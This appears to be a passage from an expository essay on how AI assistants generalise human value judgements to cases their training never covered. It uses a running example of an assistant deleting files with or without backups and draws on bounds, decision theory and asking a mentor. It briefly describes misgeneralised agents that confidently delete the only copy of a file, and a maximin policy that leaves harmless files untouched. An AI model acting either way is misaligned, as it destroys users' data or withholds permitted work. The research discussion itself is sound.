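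The moon landing also relied on evidence from elsewhere. Engineers had tested many of the parts separately and had good theories of how they would work together. Two months earlier, the Apollo 10 crew had rehearsed the descent to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. In Bob's case, Carlsmith can draw on a lifetime of experience with people, including how friends behave when they do have a chance to hurt each other.

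Developers can look for similar evidence by studying, as Carlsmith suggests, how a system's behaviour changes across comparable transitions between safe inputs. A developer might train a model on one range of safe cases, test it on another, and repeat this with many different factors. If good behaviour nearly always carried over, there would be some reason for optimism about the dangerous cases. The developer would still be assuming that the move from safe to dangerous cases resembles the moves they tested, which is a further claim about relevance.

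### Coverage without informative judgements

Even complete coverage is not enough if the judgements contain no information about the factor. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for systems that generate several solutions to a problem and then select one. In that paper, "coverage" means that a good solution is among those generated, and "identifiability" means that the available evidence distinguishes it from the bad ones.

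Suppose nine of ten possible actions are good and one is bad, and the system proposes all ten equally often whichever one is bad. After a few hundred proposals, every action has almost certainly appeared many times, but the frequencies contain no information about which is bad. Suppose a selector with no other information must then choose between actions 3 and 7. If it chooses either one more than half the time, it does worse than chance when that one is bad, so no such selector can beat chance in every case, however many proposals it receives.

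Sunkaraneni and colleagues separated the two conditions in an experiment that used a fixed set of proposed software bug fixes and varied only the information given to the model choosing among them. Without information about the surrounding code, the model's choices achieved 24% of the improvement possible with perfect selection, compared with 40% when it had that information.

The counterpart for value concepts is the earlier case in which people judged deletions without being able to see whether a backup existed. Even if many of those deletions had no backup, so that positivity holds, the verdicts don't show whether a missing backup ought to matter.

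Occasional mistakes do less harm. Sunkaraneni and colleagues show that if each comparison favours the better option with probability at least $\tfrac12 + \sigma$, and the errors are independent, the majority of $r$ comparisons is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2r\sigma^2}$. If each comparison is right 60% of the time, 150 comparisons lower this bound to 5%. But if most labellers overlook missing backups for the same reason, their errors are not independent, and a larger majority only makes the wrong verdict look more certain.

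## What can be concluded or done about a case with no support?

However carefully a developer collects judgements, an assistant will eventually meet a case that none of them covers. The judgements don't determine a verdict on that case, though they may limit what can be true of the target population as a whole. The assistant still has to respond to the case in some way.

### Bounds instead of an answer

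In the deletion example, the 1,000 judgements settle the 80% of target cases with a backup, provided that people in the target judge those cases by the same rule. Let $m_1$ be the acceptable share of requested deletions without a backup, and $m_0$ the acceptable share of unrequested ones. The acceptable share of all target deletions is then

$$\theta = 0.48 \times 1 + 0.32 \times 0 + 0.12\,m_1 + 0.08\,m_0.$$

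The source contains no information about $m_1$ or $m_0$, but each is a share and must lie between 0 and 1. If both are 0, $\theta$ is 0.48, and if both are 1, it is 0.68. The economist Charles Manski developed such worst-case bounds for surveys in which some people don't answer, and his *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (1992) shows that the width of the range is proportional to the missing share. For a yes-or-no outcome, the width equals that share, which here is 0.20. No method can narrow the range without a further assumption, because every value in it is consistent with the source.

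Even a weak assumption can help, such as that lacking a backup never makes a deletion more acceptable. Nobody accepted an unrequested deletion when there was a backup, so under this assumption $m_0$ must be 0, and the upper limit falls to 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) notes that this kind of assumption, called monotonicity, can be informative about a treatment that nobody received, whereas worst-case bounds cannot. The assumption doesn't narrow $m_1$ here, because people accepted every requested deletion with a backup. If they had accepted only 70%, $m_1$ could be at most 0.7. Monotonicity can be false, as in the earlier example of a request to erase personal data.

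| Assumption about missing backups | Acceptable share of target deletions |
|---|---|
| None | 48–68% |
| They never make a deletion more acceptable | 48–60% |
| In addition, people would accept at most 30% of the requested deletions | 48–51.6% |
| They make no difference | 60% |

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls the trade-off in this table the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. Researchers often go straight to the bottom row without noticing. Statisticians commonly treat missing data as "missing at random" by default, which here means assuming that uncovered deletions are acceptable as often as covered ones. That gives 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.60, the same answer as Rule 1. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object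 that this assumption selects one possible distribution of the missing data regardless of context.

These bounds work because a share must lie between 0 and 1. A reward model's scores have no such limits, so the unseen cases could move the average score by any amount. The median is less sensitive to unseen cases. By Manski's formula, if 80% of the target is covered, the median score of the whole target must lie between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the covered scores. If less than half is covered, the median could also take any value.

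When a combination is rare but not absent, the developer can either use the few judgements available or treat the combination as missing. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) addresses this choice for medical treatments. The method sets a threshold for rarity, uses worst-case bounds below it, and looks for the threshold that gives the narrowest valid range. In the earlier example with six source cases of requested deletions without a backup, sampling error in those cases alone makes the 95% interval about 10 percentage points wide. Ignoring the six cases would instead add 12 points of width, so they are only just worth keeping.

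### Limits on how quickly judgements change

It seems natural to assume that similar cases get similar judgements. Manski points out that continuity alone gives no information off the support, because it doesn't say how close two cases must be or how similar their judgements. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, supply the missing number. They want to predict how well one way of making decisions would perform from records of another that never took some of the same actions. They assume that the expected outcome changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance $d$ between cases, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition. If $m(z)$ is the acceptance rate for combination $z$, this gives

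$$\max_{z'}\,\big[m(z') - L\,d(z,z')\big] \;\le\; m(z) \;\le\; \min_{z'}\,\big[m(z') + L\,d(z,z')\big],$$

where $z'$ runs over the combinations that the source covers. To bound the whole target, they average these limits over the uncovered cases and add the part that the source determines.

Suppose people accept 100% of requested deletions when the backup is fresh, and the rate falls steadily to 80% when the backup is five days old, the oldest in the source. If the rate can change by at most 5 percentage points a day, it must be between 60% and 100% for a nine-day-old backup. If we also assume that the rate never rises as the backup gets older, the range is 60–80%. With a limit of 10 points a day and no assumption about direction, the range is 40–100%.

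The source can show that $L$ is too small, though this may take a lot of data. In this example, acceptance already falls by 4 points a day, so $L$ can't be lower than that. Khan and colleagues turned a set of 1,299 classified yeast samples into a decision problem and drew datasets of various sizes from it. With $L = 2$, their range included the true value, give or take 0.01, in 86% of trials with 5,000 cases. With 10,000 cases this fell to 9.5%, because the fitted outcomes usually changed faster than $L$ allowed and no valid range existed. With $L = 5$ the figure was 98%, but an $L$ that large assumes little, since two samples that differ by 0.2 in a single feature could have opposite outcomes.

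If a factor never varied in the source, the source data can't show that $L$ is too small. If we count "backup" and "no backup" as one unit apart, $L$ is the largest effect that a missing backup could have. Setting $L$ to 0.3 makes $m_1$ at least 0.7 and $m_0$ at most 0.3, which narrows the range for the whole target to 56.4–62.4%. But the 1,000 cases fit equally well with $L = 0$, which is Rule 1, or with $L = 1$, which gives the worst-case bounds. The developer has to justify any such limit from outside the data.

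### When a mechanism may have changed

A selection diagram can also produce a range instead of a yes or no about transport. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, ask how badly a trained model could perform in the target. They search over all causal models that reproduce the source data and satisfy the diagram's assumptions about which mechanisms are shared. The highest error they find is the lowest upper limit that the data and the diagram justify. When the variables take few values, the search covers a finite-dimensional set of models. For images, they represent the mechanisms with neural networks.

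In one test, classifiers had to tell whether a handwritten digit was at least five. The digits were red or green, and the colour agreed with the label in 90% of images from one source and 80% from another. The diagram allowed the colour mechanism to change in the target. An ordinary classifier had a worst-case error of about 95%, because it relied on colour and the target could reverse the pattern. Two training methods meant to resist such changes had worst-case errors of 90% and 65%, both worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. A classifier trained on grey images had a worst-case error of 25%.

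This method doesn't solve the backup problem, because Jalaldoust and colleagues assume positivity throughout. Both colours appeared with both labels in their sources, so the data contained evidence about colour, and the bound showed which classifiers had misused it. The general idea still applies when positivity fails. Some models that fit the 1,000 deletions and share the source's judgement rule reject all deletions without a backup, while others accept them all, so the range is again 48–68%. If the target's judges may use a different rule, with no limit on the difference, the range is 0–100%.

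### A narrower claim

The developer could instead claim only that 60% of deletions with a backup are acceptable. Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, calls the cases that such a claim can cover the transportable population. These are the members of the target who, given all the factors that change the result, had some chance of being in the source. Their average can differ from the average over the whole target, and the difference equals the share left out times the gap between the averages of the included and omitted cases. If a fraction $a$ of the omitted deletions, which make up 20% of the target, is acceptable, then the 60% figure differs from the whole target's rate by $0.2\,(0.6 - a)$. This ranges from an overestimate of 12 percentage points to an underestimate of 8.

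In Huang's main example, the factor that never varied is motivation. An experiment in Northern Uganda gave cash grants to young adults who had written an application and passed a screening, so everyone in it was fairly motivated. After two years, those who got a grant had done 337 more hours of vocational training than the others. Reweighting by age, education and other recorded traits lowers the estimate for the rest of the region to 207 hours, but it can't add unmotivated people to the sample. Huang therefore calculates how large the gap would have to be to cancel the effect. The omitted people would have to make up 37% of the region, and their absence from the experiment would have to account for 37% of the variation in how much people benefit. For the effect on earnings, 18% on both measures would be enough.

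Huang also explains why a uniform source can look more reliable than it is. When everyone in an experiment responds alike, the result seems robust, but it may apply only to a small group. The 1,000 deletions are an extreme case because people agreed on every one and all had backups.

A narrower claim is honest, but it answers a different question and may omit the cases that matter most. Here it omits the deletions that nobody can undo. The boundary can also be hard to state because, as Susmann and colleagues note, the remaining population is difficult to describe when there are many factors. By Huang's definition, the boundary exists even if nobody has recorded the factor that determines it, so a developer who had never thought of backups would believe the claim covered everything.

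### Tasks with many steps

The methods above are best developed for single decisions. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering several sciences, describes what happens when a system acts many times in a row. If the target can reach even one step that the source never could, reweighting whole sequences from the source becomes impossible. The survey treats bounds as the correct answer here, not as a sign that the method was too weak.

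The gaps add up quickly over a task. Suppose an assistant's task involves 20 deletions, each with an independent 12% chance of being both requested and without a backup. Only $0.88^{20}$, or about 8%, of such tasks avoid these deletions, so the verdict is open on at least part of the other 92%. Chen and colleagues list tight bounds for whole sequences as an open problem and warn that multiplying the bounds for single steps won't produce them. They also see no answer yet for language-model agents in long conversations, where users' behaviour is unknown.

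### Acting without choosing a rule

Bounds on a population don't settle what the assistant should do with the requested deletion in front of it, for which $m_1$ could be anything from 0 to 1. Manski argues that a decision-maker need not accept any of the hypotheses that fit the data, and that it is enough to compare how each action would turn out under each of them. The assistant could instead pick the simplest rule that fits, Rule 1, but Manski knows of no serious reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

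Suppose a deletion scores 5 points if it is acceptable and −100 if it isn't, and asking the user subtracts 1 point for their time and gets the right answer.

| Action | If Rule 1 is right | If Rule 2 is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the files | 5 | −100 | 100 |
| Leave them alone | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Ask, then do what the answer implies | 4 | −1 | 1 |

Dominitz and Manski describe three ways to choose. Maximin takes the action whose worst outcome is best, so the assistant leaves the files alone. Minimax regret measures how far each outcome falls short of the best one available under the same rule and takes the action whose largest shortfall is smallest, so the assistant asks. The third way gives each rule a probability and takes the action with the highest expected value. Asking is then best whenever the probability of Rule 2 is between 1% and 80%, so the developer doesn't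 need a precise estimate.

Decision theory doesn't single out one of these rules as correct, but they affect usefulness differently. Maximin rules out any action with a conceivable downside if doing nothing has no downside. If the files were temporary and deleting them wrongly lost only 2 points, an agent following maximin would still leave them alone, while one following minimax regret would ask, and would delete them if nobody were available.

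All three criteria depend on which rules are in the table. If the developer lists only rules that ignore backups, the second column disappears and deleting looks best by every criterion. Dominitz and Manski point out more generally that too short a list of possibilities can make good actions look clearly inferior. Too long a list causes the opposite problem, because almost any action will look bad under some rule.

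The assistant may also find an action that every surviving rule permits, such as copying the files somewhere safe and then deleting the originals. Both rules permit a requested deletion with a backup, and people have judged many such cases, so making the copy moves the case back into the source's support. If the correct rule is among the candidates, an action that all of them permit can't be wrong. This approach fails when the copy is itself objectionable, as with personal data that the company must erase. Leaving files alone isn't always safe either, for instance if a full disk is about to stop a hospital's server.

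### Models trained to disagree

A developer can't write down every rule that a neural network might learn, but can train several networks to fit the same judgements in different ways. Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn proposed a method in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) that trains several output heads on labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases. Every head has to get the source labels right, while training lowers the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the target cases, a measure of how much one head's answer reveals about another's. The developer then picks a head using a few new labels, preferably for the cases on which the heads disagree most. The researchers tested the method on data where a misleading feature, such as the background in a photograph of a bird, matched the label in every training example, and found heads that used the intended feature.

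In the deletion example, the method would need target logs that include files without backups, but nobody would have to judge those cases in advance. Four rules fit the source, and a version with two heads would favour the pair with the least mutual information. In the target, Rules 1 and 2 share 0.57 bits, while Rule 1 shares only 0.27 bits with a strange rule that follows the user's request when there is a backup and does the reverse when there isn't. If the network could represent all four rules, training would therefore tend towards this second pair, and neither head would learn Rule 2. The heads would still disagree on every deletion without a backup. People who judged a few of these deletions by Rule 2 would find that neither head was right, which is a good reason to collect labels of both kinds instead of trusting the better head.

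Stuart Armstrong, Rebecca Gorman and colleagues have developed this idea into a broader programme called concept extrapolation. They want a system to notice when a concept that was clear in training now has several possible meanings, and then to extend it safely, by acting cautiously or by asking people which meaning they intended. In the CoinRun paper discussed earlier, they report that an agent built this way went for the coin more reliably than the standard agent, without any new reward information. CoinRun is a favourable test because an agent can both collect the coin and run to the end of the level. An assistant cannot satisfy both "delete the file" and "keep the only copy" unless it can make another copy first.

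### Asking for help

If no action satisfies every candidate, the assistant can hand the case to a person. Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell studied when this is enough in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). In their model, an agent faces a series of cases and can either act or ask a mentor in each. Any action may cause an irreparable disaster, so the agent's overall chance of avoiding disaster is the product of its chances at each step. Small risks compound, so an agent that takes a 1% risk 500 times has less than a 1% chance of avoiding disaster.

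"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, any agent must either keep asking a mentor about a constant fraction of cases or be almost certain to cause a disaster. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are harmless and someone corrects them, both the rate of questions and the agent's shortfall compared with the mentor can approach zero over time. A 2025 follow-up by Plaut and colleagues extends this to environments where the agent's actions affect the situations it meets later.

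The guarantee also assumes that what the mentor would do in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case, so the agent can transfer answers between them. This resembles the assumption about $L$ and has the same weakness. A log without a backup can look almost identical to one with a backup, so the agent may reuse the answer for one in the other without asking the mentor.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Tu Trinh and colleagues let CoinRun agents ask for help and compared several rules for when to do so. Help consistently improved performance, but under the rules that relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had already gone wrong. The researchers found signs that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all, which would leave the agent unable to notice that the coin had moved. A deletion assistant trained only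 on machines with backups could likewise fail to represent whether a backup exists, and would then confidently delete the only copy of a file. A separate check for a backup before each deletion would be more dependable, but someone has to have thought of backups to add it.

The opposite failure is to ask too often. If the assistant handles 1,000 deletions a month, about 120 will be requested ones without a backup, and people can manage that many questions. If it asks whenever anything about a log is new, it may ask about nearly all 1,000, since raw text almost always differs in some way. People who have to confirm that many deletions may well stop reading the questions before they click, including the 120 important ones.

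Settling a rule saves more effort than settling a single deletion. If the developer collects a few judgements about requested deletions without a backup and updates the assistant, most later questions become unnecessary. How many other cases those judgements settle depends on how the factors combine. In the earlier example with 512 unseen combinations, judgements of one combination could settle all of them or only that one.

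### When people have no settled view

All of this assumes that people know the answer when asked. Users usually do when the files are their own, and asking can also lead them to make a better-informed request. If a user replies "yes, delete it, I know there's no other copy", that informed request may make the deletion acceptable. The assistant then doesn't need to know whether Rule 1 or Rule 2 is correct for requests made in ignorance.

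Shared files are harder because the person who asked may want them gone while colleagues still need them, and the company may never have decided whose wishes count. If labellers are evenly split for this reason, collecting more labels will measure the split more precisely but won't show which verdict is right. Training on the majority view would turn a narrow and possibly temporary lead into a fixed rule. Someone with authority over the files has to decide, and the developer can record that decision and its reasons as a policy, not as more data about people's opinions. Until then, keeping a copy that everyone can still reach leaves the choice open, though it takes up storage and allows any harm the files do to continue.
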